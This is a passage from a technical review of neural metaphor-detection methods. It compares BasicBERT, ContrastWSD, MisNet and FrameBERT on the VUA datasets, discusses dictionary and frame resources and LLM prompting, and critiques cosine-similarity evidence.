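For "back", the literal examples include a person standing "with his back to the cedar tree". Li and colleagues report that the detector correctly marks "back" as metaphorical in "back door" and "back yard" when it uses this comparison, but misses both without it. For "get", the literal examples include "where do you get your carrots from?", and with the comparison the detector finds the metaphor in "get up you lazy bugger!". Li and colleagues picked these cases by hand, so the cases only illustrate the idea.

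A word labelled literal does not always have its basic meaning. For example, the Pragglejaz Group did not mark the "for" in "For years" as metaphorical, even though "for" has a more basic use, so it would count as a literal example for BasicBERT. The vector *b* is therefore an average over uses that annotators did not call metaphorical. This is probably closer to the basic meaning than an average over all uses, but it is not the basic meaning itself.

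When a word has no literal examples in the training data, BasicBERT uses the isolated vector in place of *b*, so the new comparison repeats MelBERT's. Li and colleagues suggest dictionaries as a better source of basic meanings, and *ContrastWSD* (2023) takes them from dictionary definitions. A language model could also write the missing examples. *Curriculum-style Data Augmentation for LLM-based Metaphor Detection* (2024) prompts a model for a sentence that uses a given verb in its "direct and obvious meaning", though its purpose is to make more training data for a detector.

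### Scores with and without the basic vector

BasicBERT reaches an F1 of 79.0 on VUA-18 and 73.3 on VUA-20, compared with MelBERT's 78.5 and 72.3. Both differences were significant over ten runs with different random seeds (p = 0.022 and 0.006). Without the basic vector, F1 falls to 78.3 and 72.2. This reduced version has the same parts as MelBERT and nearly matches its scores, so it is a fairer baseline than the reduced networks in MelBERT's own ablation.

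The gain comes entirely from recall. On VUA-18, adding the basic vector raises recall from 75.1% to 78.5% and lowers precision from 81.7% to 79.5%, and VUA-20 shows the same pattern. Lowering the score at which the detector labels a word metaphorical would also trade precision for recall. Li and colleagues do not test how much of the gain the version without the basic vector could get that way.

They do split the results by whether the target word has literal examples in the training data:

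| Test words | Number | F1 with basic vector | F1 without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VUA-18, literal examples | 38,825 | 81.1 | 80.7 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| VUA-18, none | 5,122 | 67.3 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| VUA-20, literal examples | 18,060 | 74.7 | 73.3 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| VUA-20, none | 4,136 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 86.9 | 87.6 |

By these counts, 11.7% of the VUA-18 test words and 18.6% of the VUA-20 ones lack literal examples. (Li and colleagues give 13% and 22%, apparently because they divide by the number of words that do have examples.) Words without examples have no basic vector, so if the vector works as intended, it should help only the words with examples. This holds on VUA-20, where words with examples gain 1.4 points and the rest gain none. On VUA-18, however, words with examples gain 0.4 points and words without them gain 0.8. The group without examples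 is small, so this could be noise, but the VUA-18 result gives little support to the idea that the vector works as intended.

The fallback may also leak information about the labels. If a word in the training data has no literal examples, every training use of it is metaphorical. A network that can distinguish an isolated vector from an average of contextual ones could therefore learn that the fallback means "metaphorical". It would then apply that label too often at test time to words that never appeared in training.

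The table is consistent with that. For words without literal examples, accuracy drops by 0.6 or 0.7 points while F1 stays level or rises, which can only happen if the detector finds more true metaphors but also wrongly marks more literal words. Judging by the rounded figures for VUA-20, it finds about 30 more metaphors and wrongly marks about 60 more literal words. Words with examples show the same pattern more weakly on VUA-18, so the fallback is at most part of the explanation.

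Li and colleagues also claim that the F1 of 81.1 on VUA-18 words with literal examples reaches a "theoretical upper bound", because agreement between annotators is around 0.8. But annotator agreement is a different measure from F1. If the 0.8 is a kappa, the usual measure for this kind of annotation, we can convert it. For two annotators who each mark a share *p* of the words,

F1 = κ + (1 − κ) *p*

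when we score one against the other. With κ = 0.8 and the 12.4% share of metaphors in VUA-18, the F1 is about 82.5. Even this is not a ceiling. If annotators make independent slips and then correct them in discussion, a detector that has learned the underlying rule can match the final labels better than the annotators first matched each other. The claim also says little about basic meanings, since the version without the basic vector already scores 80.7 on the same words.

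### What the cosines measure

The most striking evidence for BasicBERT is a direct comparison of its vectors on VUA-20. Li and colleagues call the measure cosine distance, but higher values mean more alike, so it is cosine similarity:

| Contextual vector compared with | Metaphorical uses | Literal uses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated vector | 0.516 | 0.642 | 0.126 |
| Basic vector | −0.082 | 0.809 | 0.891 |

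The isolated vector is on average closer to literal uses than to metaphorical ones, so it carries some information that separates the two, even though for words like "back" it is closer to metaphorical uses. The gap between literal and metaphorical uses is about seven times as large for the basic vector, and Li and colleagues conclude that BasicBERT has learned the difference between metaphorical and literal expressions well.

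Fine-tuning could explain much of this gap. The cosines come from a network already trained on metaphor labels, and those same labels determine which sentences go into *b*. Fine-tuning trains the encoder to separate literal from metaphorical uses. Once it does, any average of literal uses will be close to other literal uses and far from metaphorical ones, whether or not it represents a basic meaning.

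A toy example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each contextual vector has just two parts, a vector *u* that identifies the word and a label part of length *k* at right angles to it, which points one way for literal uses and the opposite way for metaphorical ones. The basic vector is an average of literal uses, so it has the literal label part. Its cosine with a literal use is 1, and its cosine with a metaphorical use is

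(‖*u*‖² − *k*²) / (‖*u*‖² + *k*²)

which is 0 when the two parts are equally long and negative when the label part is longer. An isolated vector with no label part would have a cosine of 0.71 with both kinds of use when the parts are equally long. This is fairly similar to the measured pattern, although nothing in the example represents a word sense.

The negative cosine is also unusual for a model that has not been trained on metaphor labels. *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2020) compared the vector of each word in context with the closest of that word's sense vectors in BERT-Large, a bigger version of BERT. The cosines ran from about 0.5 to 0.9, even when the closest sense was the wrong one. Other senses would score lower, since these are the closest matches, but an average below zero between two uses of the same word still suggests that fine-tuning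 has pushed their vectors apart.

Absolute cosines are hard to interpret. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that contextual vectors are spread unevenly over directions in every layer of the models he tested. Vectors that point in similar directions have a high cosine even if their meanings are unrelated. To reduce this problem, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, subtract the average vector over their 5,000-word vocabulary from each word's vector before computing cosines. Li and colleagues mention no such correction, so it is hard to say whether their cosine of 0.516 is high or low.

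It is also unclear how BasicBERT could use the gap. Li and colleagues describe linear layers that compare the vectors and a final step that sums their outputs. Unless the code includes a nonlinear step that the paper leaves out, the basic vector has the same limited role as the GloVe vector in RNN_HG, and the network cannot compute a cosine between *c* and *b*. BasicBERT also has about 253 million parameters, roughly as many as two base-size RoBERTa encoders. If the literal examples go through their own encoder, the cosine compares the outputs of two differently trained networks, and removing the basic vector also removes a good deal of capacity.

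One check would be to measure the same cosines in a frozen RoBERTa, which was not trained on the labels. Another would be to replace the basic vector of "back" with the average vector for literal uses of an unrelated word. If the cosines for metaphorical and literal uses of "back" still differed by nearly as much, the gap would mostly reflect the labels.

### Words alone and words averaged over sentences

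BasicBERT changes MelBERT's reference vector in two ways. It computes the vector from whole sentences instead of the word alone, and it uses only literal sentences. Using whole sentences might help by itself, and there is more general research on that change.

Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, point out that a word alone is an unnatural input, which the model probably never saw in training. They compared the vectors of words given alone with averages of each word's vectors across Wikipedia sentences. The test used 4,917 word pairs that people had rated for similarity or relatedness, and measured how closely the ranking of the pairs by cosine matched their ranking by the ratings. In BERT, the averages did substantially better than the vectors of words alone, and the result held across the other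 models they tested.

Using more sentences also raised the correlation with human ratings. On a set of verb pairs, the correlation for the 12-layer BERT rose from 0.30 to 0.39 as the total number of sentences went from 10,000 to a million. Part of that rise may be because fewer words lacked example sentences in the larger samples. Words with no example sentences got their isolated vectors, as in BasicBERT.

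Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, found a smaller advantage for averaging a word's vectors across sentences. They tested BERT models for six languages on five tasks and concluded that isolated vectors perform worse than averages over 10 or 100 sentences, though sometimes only slightly. For predicting relations between English words, such as synonymy, the best F1 was 0.718 with isolated vectors and 0.722 with averages. Ten sentences worked almost as well as 100.

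Their detailed results also include exceptions. In a task that matches words with their translations, isolated vectors did better for all four language pairs that include Russian (0.488 to 0.461 for English and Russian, for example). The Russian sentences came from United Nations documents and the English ones from the European Parliament. Perhaps averages over such narrow sets of texts represent a word's official uses better than its general meaning.

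The choice of layer often mattered more than the choice between isolated and averaged vectors. With isolated vectors, Vulić and colleagues got an average word-similarity score of 0.561 from the lower layers and 0.218 from the top six. For the 12-layer RoBERTa, Bommasani and colleagues got their best results from the lowest layer on all four sets of word pairs. Without further training, the top layers seem to be a poor source of general word meaning. MelBERT and BasicBERT take their vectors from RoBERTa's top layer, but fine-tuning changes the top layers, so these figures do not carry over directly to the two models.

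*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) is the most recent direct comparison. It covers five encoders and five decoders, the largest with 32 billion parameters. For each word, they extracted three vectors: one for the word alone, one from the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and an average over 50 web sentences. They then used linear probes to predict 58 word properties, including concreteness, emotional tone and frequency, from the vectors. To correct for chance, they subtracted each probe's score on randomly shuffled property values from its score on the real ones.

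Adding context raised the median corrected score by 0.112 in *R*² (the share of variation that the probe explains), and scores rose for every property. The average over 50 sentences scored highest, but the single question scored almost as high. The question gives no hint about which sense of the word is meant, so most of the improvement can't come from seeing the word used in its different senses. An isolated vector seems to perform poorly largely because a bare word is an odd input. Tikhomirova and Wulff add that a lower score means the information is harder for a linear probe to read, not that it is missing.

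These tests show that averages are better general-purpose word vectors, which is not the same as being closer to the basic meaning. The human ratings apply to a word as a whole, so a vector can fit them well and still lean towards a common figurative sense. For averages over ordinary text, Li and colleagues' objection actually holds exactly. If a share *p*ₛ of the sampled sentences use sense *s*, and *m*ₛ is the mean vector of those uses, the average over all the sentences is

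*v* = Σₛ *p*ₛ *m*ₛ

by simple arithmetic. An average over random sentences with "back" would consist mostly of its common senses, whichever those are. The remedy is to choose the sentences, which BasicBERT does by label. *Deriving Word Vectors from Contextualized Language Models using Topic-Aware Mention Selection* (2021) chooses them by topic, without metaphor labels, and many of the resulting vectors match separate senses. Others divide a single sense, such as "strength" in physical and military contexts.

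Li and colleagues did not test a version of BasicBERT that averages over randomly chosen sentences instead of literal ones. If that version scored as well as the one with literal examples, the gain of about one point would come from natural input or extra capacity, not from the basic meaning. If it scored no better than MelBERT, the gain would depend on choosing literal sentences, though the network might still be using them as clues to a word's labels.

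## Adding dictionaries, word senses and frames

BasicBERT has no basic vector for a word that lacks literal examples in its training data. A dictionary covers many more words and lists the senses of "back" or "get" separately instead of blending them into one vector. It is less clear how much this helps a model that already has the contextual embedding. A fine-tuned RoBERTa that reads only the sentence scores 77.5 on VUA-18, so a dictionary can improve on that only by adding information that the sentence and the training labels don't provide.

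### Comparing two definitions

*ContrastWSD* presents a detector that follows MIP more literally than MelBERT does. It compares a definition of the word's meaning in the sentence with a definition of its basic meaning. ("WSD" stands for word sense disambiguation.) One of its test sentences is about toxic chemicals "bound for this plant in Gwent", where the annotators marked "plant" as metaphorical. The detector handles it in six steps:

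1. A separate BERT, fine-tuned to match sentences with definitions, reads the sentence with "plant" marked and picks the WordNet definition that fits best. Here it picks "Buildings for carrying on industrial labor".
2. For the basic meaning, the detector takes the first definition in Wiktionary, whose guidelines recommend listing senses in a logical order. The first definition of "plant" describes an organism that is not an animal.
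3. RoBERTa reads each definition with the word "plant" in front of it, as in a dictionary entry. Averaging its output over all the tokens gives a vector *d* for the meaning in the sentence and a vector *b* for the basic meaning.
4. A learned layer *f* receives both vectors and their cosine: *m* = *f*([*d*; *b*; cos(*d*, *b*)]).
5. Two more layers compare the contextual embedding of "plant" in the sentence with the vectors at "plant" in front of the two definitions.
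6. A classifier combines the three results into a label.

MelBERT has to learn how to measure the distance between two vectors, whereas ContrastWSD supplies the cosine directly. Every occurrence of "plant" with the same chosen sense also has the same definitions, and therefore the same *m*. Step 4 therefore can't produce the inconsistent labels that Hall Maudslay and Teufel found in MelBERT, though step 5 still can because it uses the sentence.

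"Plant" occurs 15 times in the VUA-20 test set, and 14 of those uses are metaphorical. In the best of five training runs, MelBERT labelled all 15 as literal. ContrastWSD correctly labelled the literal use and 6 of the metaphors. It missed the other 8 either because the sense selector chose the wrong definition or because the layers that use the sentence outweighed the right definition.

The literal use is in "It is a good time to plant hardy shrubs too", where "plant" is a verb. The selector chose a definition of the noun, a living organism that can't move about. This resembles the first Wiktionary definition, which is also for the noun, so the detector correctly labels the use "literal" even though the selected word sense is wrong.

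Averaged over five runs, ContrastWSD scores 79.5 on VUA-18 and 73.1 on VUA-20, while MelBERT scores 78.7 and 72.4 under the same settings. If the senses are responsible for this lead, it should be larger for words that have them. WordNet leaves out prepositions and other function words. Where the selector finds no sense, ContrastWSD uses the word itself in place of the definition and works much like MelBERT. When *ContrastWSD* removes words without a sense from the training and test data, the lead grows from 0.8 to 1.4 points on VUA-18 and from 0.7 to 1.3 on VUA-20. BasicBERT's basic vector failed a similar check on VUA-18. Some of ContrastWSD's lead may still come from the cosine and the extra layers, since the paper doesn't test the same network without definitions.

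### Example sentences, definitions and frames

Zhang and Liu (2022), in *Metaphor Detection via Linguistics Enhanced Siamese Network*, argue that a word's meaning is not simply the average of its definition, so their detector, MisNet, represents the basic meaning with an example sentence instead. For the verb "attack", it takes the example under the first sense of the verb's entry in an Oxford dictionary, "In February the Germans attacked Verdun". An encoder reads the word, its part of speech and this example together, and the output at the standalone "attack" becomes the basic vector *b*. Because MisNet looks up the right part of speech, it follows MIPVU more closely than ContrastWSD does with "plant".

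MisNet then feeds a linear layer [*c*; *b*; |*c* − *b*|; *c* ∗ *b*], where *c* is the contextual embedding and the last two parts are the absolute differences and products of matching entries. Those two parts let the layer respond to how far apart *c* and *b* are, which RNN_HG's linear layer could not do.

MisNet scores 79.4 on VUA-18. Without the example sentences, the basic vector comes from just the word and its part of speech, and the score falls to 78.2. Without the MIP comparison, it falls to 77.6, so comparing with the word alone adds 0.6 points and the example sentence adds another 1.2. But gaps of this size can also arise from a change that should do no harm. When Zhang and Liu gave the comparison layers only the two vectors, the score was 78.7, and adding the products lowered it to 78.1, even though the network could have learned to ignore them.

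MisNet finds some metaphors only when it is given example sentences, including a "tightened" ban, a financial "crash" and the debt "ceiling". These are all conventional, as we would expect if a better basic meaning helps mainly where SPV fails. Both versions miss the metaphor in "She bought it", where the sentence doesn't show whether she paid for something or believed it.

*MIss RoBERTa WiLDe* (Babieno, Takeshita and colleagues, 2022) made a smaller change, keeping MelBERT's design but replacing the isolated word with its first Wiktionary definition, which ContrastWSD later used too. The version that includes a cosine scored 79.1 on VUA-18 and 72.7 on VUA-20 when *ContrastWSD* retrained it, 0.4 and 0.3 points above MelBERT. ContrastWSD scores another 0.4 points higher on each, so choosing the sense in context seems to add about as much as the basic definition does. On VUA Verbs, though,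 the system with only the basic definition scores slightly higher (76.5 against 76.0) when both train on VUA-20.

Frames are coarser than dictionary senses. FrameNet, a database of English, groups words into frames according to the type of situation they describe. In *FrameBERT* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues, who also built BasicBERT, fine-tuned a second RoBERTa on about 19,000 FrameNet annotations to predict frames. They then added this model's vectors for the sentence, the word in the sentence and the word alone to the corresponding vectors in MelBERT.

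Given "face" alone, the second encoder assigns it to frames such as Body_parts and Facial_expression. Given the sentence "staff face sarcasm in nearby pubs", it assigns the word to Confronting_problem and Resolve_problem, and the difference suggests a metaphor. This example again compares a verb with a noun, which MIPVU normally avoids. In "hot computers are slow", "hot" has the same frames with and without the sentence, and FrameBERT correctly labels it literal.

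FrameBERT scores 78.8 on VUA-18 and 73.0 on VUA-20. Li and colleagues tested the contribution of the frames on VUA-18 in three ways:

- Shuffling the frame vectors among examples at test time lowers F1 to 68.3. The trained network clearly depends on these vectors, but a network can depend heavily on an input that tells it little it couldn't have learned elsewhere.
- Shuffling them during training as well gives 75.8. This is below the 77.9 that Li and colleagues got from MelBERT, so the shuffled vectors probably do harm as noise and the result is a poor baseline.
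- Leaving out the FrameNet training but keeping the second encoder gives 77.6. This is the fairest comparison, because the network stays the same size, and it puts the value of FrameNet at 1.2 points.

Another team's paper, *ContrastWSD*, did not reproduce FrameBERT's advantage over MelBERT. Its retrained FrameBERT averaged 78.0 on VUA-18 and 72.3 on VUA-20, slightly below MelBERT on both. Li and colleagues checked FrameBERT's predicted frames by hand and found the right one among the top three in 178 of 200 cases. They checked only cases that FrameBERT got right and MelBERT got wrong, so frame prediction may be less accurate on ordinary examples.

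### Concreteness ratings

Concreteness ratings are a simpler resource, with one number for each word. The most commonly used set covers about 37,000 English words on a five-point scale. *Deep Learning-Based Knowledge Injection for Metaphor Detection* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviews a system by Gong and colleagues (2020) that uses the ratings as input features. The system also uses features from a topic model, a database of verb classes and WordNet. The review gives only the combined score, so it provides no fair estimate of what concreteness contributes by itself.

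The ratings should be informative because metaphors often apply a concrete word to something abstract. In *Verifying Claims About Metaphors with Large-Scale Automatic Metaphor Identification*, Aono, Sasano and Takeda (2024) used MisNet to label 49 verbs as metaphorical or literal in sentences from a billion-sentence web corpus. For every verb, the objects were less concrete on average when MisNet labelled the verb metaphorical ("attack an idea") than when it labelled it literal ("attack a ship"). On a concreteness scale of roughly 1 to 5, the objects averaged 3.16 for metaphorical verbs and 3.99 for literal ones.

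MisNet receives no concreteness ratings. If the labels it assigns follow concreteness this closely, it probably learned the connection from pretraining and the metaphor labels it was trained on, so explicit ratings would add little. The concreteness scores that Aono and colleagues used also came from models that predict concreteness from word embeddings. Like Tikhomirova and Wulff's probes, which recovered concreteness from frozen vectors, this suggests that the embeddings already contain much of the information the ratings would add.

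### How much the resources add

The table compares each system with one that lacks the resource. All use the base version of RoBERTa. The first two rows come from the ablations by Zhang and Liu and by Li and colleagues, and the next three from the five-run averages in *ContrastWSD*. The differences are calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Resource | Compared with | F1 on VUA-18 | F1 on VUA-20 |
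|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary example sentences (MisNet) | MisNet with only the word and its part of speech | 78.2 → 79.4 (+1.2) | – |
| FrameNet (FrameBERT) | FrameBERT without training on frames | 77.6 → 78.8 (+1.2) | – |
| FrameNet (FrameBERT, retrained) | MelBERT | 78.7 → 78.0 (−0.6) | 72.4 → 72.3 (−0.1) |
| First Wiktionary definition | MelBERT | 78.7 → 79.1 (+0.4) | 72.4 → 72.7 (+0.3) |
| Chosen WordNet sense and first Wiktionary definition (ContrastWSD) | MelBERT | 78.7 → 79.5 (+0.8) | 72.4 → 73.1 (+0.7) |
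| Concreteness ratings | No fair comparison | – | – |

The first two rows best isolate the effect of the resource, because the rest of the network stays the same. The other three also reflect changes in architecture. None of the gains is large, and MelBERT's own score on VUA-18 ranges from 77.9 to 78.7 depending on who trains it. ContrastWSD's lead over MelBERT is statistically significant on both datasets, so the gain from definitions is probably real, but it is about a point at most.

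The effect is larger on content words than in the overall figures. When the VUA-18 test words are split by part of speech, ContrastWSD beats MelBERT by 2.2 points on adverbs, 1.7 on adjectives and 1.4 on verbs. Its 0.8-point gain on nouns is not significant.

Dictionaries also seem to help more when labels are scarce. With about 15,500 labelled verbs for training, MelBERT scores 65.6 on VUA Verbs and ContrastWSD 72.5. With the 160,154 training words of VUA-20, they score 74.3 and 76.0. A poorly placed threshold probably explains part of the first gap, since MelBERT found 81% of the metaphorical verbs but only 55% of the verbs it labelled metaphorical were. Still, we would expect the lead to shrink with more labels if a detector can learn from them much of what it could otherwise get from the dictionary. RoBERTa surely learns in pretraining that a plant can be a factory, but it may not learn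 that annotators treat the organism as the basic meaning. It can learn that from either labels or definitions.

### Metaphor as a property of a sense

A dictionary would be more useful if it said which of its senses are metaphorical, but WordNet rarely does. Hall Maudslay and Teufel trained a model to supply these labels, a task they call metaphorical polysemy detection. They write the probability that an occurrence *t* of a word is metaphorical as

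P(metaphorical | *t*) = Σₛ P(metaphorical | *s*) P(*s* | *t*)

where the sum is over the word's senses *s*. A sense selector estimates P(*s* | *t*) from the sentence, and the new model rates each sense without seeing the sentence. Suppose that for "The government has come under attack", the selector gives a probability of 0.9 to the criticism sense and 0.1 to the military one. If the ratings of these senses are 0.95 and 0.05, the result is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

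No corpus had labels for both senses and metaphors, so Hall Maudslay and Teufel trained the two models together, with sense labels from SemCor and metaphor labels from the VU Amsterdam corpus. To test the ratings, two annotators labelled the senses of 98 words from a large list of conventional metaphors. Given one metaphorical and one literal sense of the same word, the better version of the model ranked the metaphorical one higher about 78% of the time. Ratings averaged from MelBERT's predictions did so 65% of the time. For words not in the training data, the figures were 64% and 50% (chance).

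The full system also detects metaphors in text. It scores 65.9 to MelBERT's 62.6 on data with only conventional metaphors, but 63.1 to MelBERT's 63.8 when the data also include novel ones. The two systems differ in too many ways for these scores to measure what the senses add. *ContrastWSD* reports 73.8 for its own detector on the data with both kinds of metaphor, about ten points above both systems. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in training or implementation, because ContrastWSD beats MelBERT by less than a point on VUA-18 and VUA-20 when the same team trains both.

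The formula also explains why looking up senses can work for conventional metaphors and fail for novel ones. The result is a weighted average of the ratings, so it can never be higher than the highest rating:

P(metaphorical | *t*) ≤ maxₛ P(metaphorical | *s*)

For "attack", the list includes the criticism sense, which has a high rating, so the selector only needs to choose it. In "The government torpedoed the housing bill", even a perfect selector would have to choose a sense about actual torpedoes, because the list has no other. If that sense has a low rating, the system calls the word literal regardless of the sentence.

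The same problem affects ContrastWSD's comparison of definitions, as its two examples with "honey" show. In a line about hearing "my honey callin'", the selector chooses the sense of a beloved person, which contrasts with the substance that bees make, and only ContrastWSD finds the metaphor. In the other example, mountain tops look "as though honey had been poured lightly over them". The selector correctly chooses the bees' product, so the two definitions agree, but ContrastWSD still labels the word metaphorical. MelBERT does too, so the rest of the sentence was enough and the definitions were probably unnecessary.

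### Wrong senses, missing senses and metonymy

Detecting even conventional metaphors depends on the selector choosing a suitable sense. The better of the two selectors that Hall Maudslay and Teufel used scored 76.8 on a standard test, so it got roughly a quarter of the words wrong. Many of these errors don't affect whether a word is labeled metaphorical. For example, WordNet has separate senses for adopting a policy and adopting a faith, but both are metaphorical, so only confusing one of them with adopting a child would change the label. The selector's training data is also limited, and includes all the senses of only 9.4% of the words in the metaphor test data.

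WordNet has no entries for prepositions, one of the most common types of metaphor in the VUA data, so Hall Maudslay and Teufel had to remove them. Some entries it does have combine literal and metaphorical uses. A single sense of "birth", for example, covers both the birth of a child and "the birth of a new age".

That example comes from *ChainNet* (Hall Maudslay, Teufel and colleagues, 2024), which records how the senses of about 6,500 English nouns develop from one another. Each sense is either a starting point, called a prototype, or an extension of another sense by metaphor or metonymy. The noun "march" can mean the act of marching, a procession of people, or a steady advance, as in "the march of science". The procession sense extends the first by metonymy, because a procession is the group of people who perform the act. The steady advance extends the procession sense by metaphor, keeping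 the feature "gradually advances" and losing "is a group of people".

Comparing definitions doesn't reliably separate metaphor from metonymy. The neck of a bottle is a metaphor because it resembles the body part, while neck as a cut of meat is a metonymy. Both definitions differ from that of the body part, so a low cosine between definitions doesn't distinguish the two. MIP does, because it requires that the meaning in context be understood by comparison with the basic meaning. A trained detector might learn the distinction from labels, but the size of the difference between definitions doesn't help it.

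ChainNet also shows how hard it is to choose a word's basic sense, or prototype. Annotators were told to prefer the sense that people think of today, so the prototype of "train" is the locomotive, although a train of camels is the older meaning. They agreed only moderately on which senses are metaphors, with a kappa of 0.51, but this rose to 0.78 for words where they had chosen the same prototype. Much of their disagreement about metaphor was therefore about which sense is basic.

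MisNet and ContrastWSD take the first dictionary entry as a word's basic meaning. Yang and colleagues warn that such rules can introduce noise, and Hall Maudslay and Teufel told their annotators that the basic meaning need not come first. ChainNet could supply better choices for nouns, but Hall Maudslay and colleagues did not test it in a metaphor detector.

### Asking a large model for the basic meaning

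A large language model might replace the dictionary if it can state basic meanings itself. Hicke and Kristensen-McLachlan (2024), in *SCIENCE IS EXPLORATION*, prompted three OpenAI models with the MIP step on basic meanings, almost word for word, and two worked examples. Each model had to say whether each word in a sentence has a more basic meaning and, if so, what that meaning is. The two researchers checked the answers by hand for 100 sentences from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's book on everyday metaphor.

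GPT-4o did best, finding all the book's metaphors in 74% of the sentences and giving correct basic meanings in 65% (Fuoli, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Metaphor identification using large language models*). For "Let's not let Thailand become another Vietnam", it gave the country as the basic meaning and a situation like the Vietnam War as the meaning in context. So when GPT-4o found the metaphors, it usually got their basic meanings right too. The book is well known, though, so its examples may well have been in the training data.

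GPT-4o was worse at recognising when a word is used in its basic meaning. On TroFi it found 94% of the nonliteral verbs but correctly labelled only 54% of the literal ones. Its F1 of 82.3 is not comparable with MelBERT's 62.0, because the two models were tested on different versions of TroFi. The published figures imply that about 57% of the verbs in GPT-4o's version count as nonliteral, compared with 43.5% in MelBERT's. Labelling every verb nonliteral would give an F1 of about 73 on GPT-4o's version.

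Fuoli and colleagues tested ten newer or smaller models on 94 film reviews, in which human coders had marked 2,599 metaphorical expressions. The coders marked whole phrases where appropriate and included similes, so these results are not comparable with VUA scores either. OpenAI's o3 reached a median F1 of 73 out of 100 with only instructions, and 74 with access to the coders' rulebook. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the reviews gave the best result, 79.

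One part of the study comes close to testing whether stating basic meanings helps. Some prompts contained annotated example sentences, and others also explained each annotation by giving the word's basic and figurative meanings. The explanations raised F1 by about 2 points on average across the models, and o3 reached an F1 of 76 with them. In the examples, each explanation came after the annotation. If a model followed that order, it stated the basic meaning too late to affect its labels, so the benefit probably came from reading the examples. Asking for the basic meaning before the label would be a better test.

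The fine-tuned model's errors include disagreements with the coders about what counts as a metaphor, which suggests that knowledge of meanings was not the main obstacle. The largest group of metaphors it missed were highly conventional, such as "the very near future" and a film that "contains" something. The model also marked "red herring" as a metaphor, but the coders did not, because they saw no present-day similarity between the fish and a misleading clue.

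The same problem probably contributed to the low VUA-18 scores of the large models that Otmakhova and colleagues tested. Fuoli and colleagues cite a similar result by Liang and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-4 reached an F1 of only 30.4 on sentences from the VU Amsterdam corpus.

A large model could instead write the dictionary and leave the labelling to a trained detector. Fuoli and colleagues describe one attempt, by a different Yang and colleagues (2024), who asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for typical literal subjects and objects of each verb. Their system labels a verb metaphorical when its subject and object fit none of the resulting topics, and it reached an F1 of 70.1. This tests selectional preferences. To test basic meanings instead, we could replace the Wiktionary definitions in ContrastWSD with ones from a current model. Those definitions would probably be good enough to make the test worthwhile,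 since the explanations GPT-4o wrote for Fuoli and colleagues' example sentences needed only two minor corrections.

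## Similarity tests on models not trained for metaphor

Fine-tuning on metaphor labels may have created most of the gap in BasicBERT's cosines. Testing a frozen model without that fine-tuning rules out this explanation. If its vector for "twist" in "Don't twist my words" is closer to "distort" than to "bend", the model must have learned that from ordinary text.

A cosine is also a stricter test than a classifier because it has no trained weights, whereas a classifier can learn which of the 768 numbers separate two kinds of use and ignore the rest. A clear difference in cosine is therefore stronger evidence than a good classifier score that the embeddings distinguish the two uses. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that they don't, because a classifier might still separate them.

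### What besides meaning affects a cosine

The tendency of contextual vectors to point in similar directions, which Ethayarajh measured, is called anisotropy. A simplified case shows its effect on cosines. Suppose every vector in a layer is the sum of a shared part *m* and a part specific to the word, at right angles to *m* and of length *r*. For two words with specific parts *u* and *v*,

cos(*m* + *u*, *m* + *v*) = *a* + (1 − *a*) cos(*u*, *v*), where *a* = ‖*m*‖² / (‖*m*‖² + *r*²)

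If *a* is 0.8, two unrelated words have a cosine of 0.8, and a difference of 0.5 between the specific parts shrinks to 0.1. A high cosine therefore may not show that two words are related, and even a small difference between cosines may matter. Researchers usually measure the cosine between unrelated items in the same layer and use it as a baseline.

Sentence vectors are often just averages of their word vectors, so two long sentences that differ in one phrase get a high cosine even if the change ruins the meaning. If the metaphorical phrases in a test contain rarer words than the literal ones, a difference in cosine may also be due to word frequency.

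Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a vector. Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2023), in *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things*, found some information about idioms in both GloVe and BERT vectors, but conflicting evidence on whether the length carries any of it. If the length does carry some, none of the tests below would detect that part.

### Figurative and literal landmarks in BERT

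In *A howling success or a working sea?*, Pedinotti, Di Palma and colleagues (2021) tested a 12-layer and a 24-layer BERT on 47 conventional and 53 novel metaphors. They matched each metaphor with a literal sentence and a nonsense sentence of the same structure. For example, they matched "I could almost taste victory" with the literal "I can taste ginger in this cake" and the nonsense "I could almost wash victory". Twenty English speakers rated how meaningful each sentence was on a scale from 1 to 7. Literal sentences averaged 5.45, conventional metaphors 4.86, novel metaphors 3.69 and nonsense sentences 2.70.

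Pedinotti and colleagues used probabilities rather than vectors to compare metaphors with nonsense. They hid each word in turn, had BERT predict it from the rest of the sentence, and added up the log probabilities. These scores had a rank correlation of about 0.50 with the human ratings. In the 12-layer model, novel metaphors averaged −4.10 and nonsense −4.96, a significant difference. Conventional metaphors scored between literal sentences and novel metaphors, but did not differ significantly from either.

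Pedinotti and colleagues suggest that BERT learns common associations, such as "whispering wind", and extends them to new sentences like "The sea whispered on the sand". That would explain why BERT gives novel metaphors a higher probability than nonsense. But a model can give a sentence a high probability without representing what it means.

To test for meaning, Pedinotti and colleagues used the landmark method, which the psychologist Walter Kintsch proposed in 2000. For each metaphor, they chose two sets of words, called landmarks. For "The flowers nodded in the wind", the figurative landmarks are "movement", "wave" and "sway", and the literal ones are "assent", "head" and "greeting". They used BERT to compute a vector for each landmark in a sentence from a dictionary entry, averaged the vectors in each set, and checked which average had the higher cosine with the metaphor's vector. For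 the metaphor's vector, they tried both the sum of all the word vectors in the sentence and the vector of the metaphorical word only, here "nodded".

The table gives the share of the 100 metaphors that lay nearer the figurative landmarks:

| Vector | GloVe | 12-layer BERT, best layer | 24-layer BERT, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 47% | 61% (layer 10) | 63% (layer 20) |
| Metaphorical word, read in its sentence | 13% | about 49% (layer 11) | about 46% (layers 19 and 23) |

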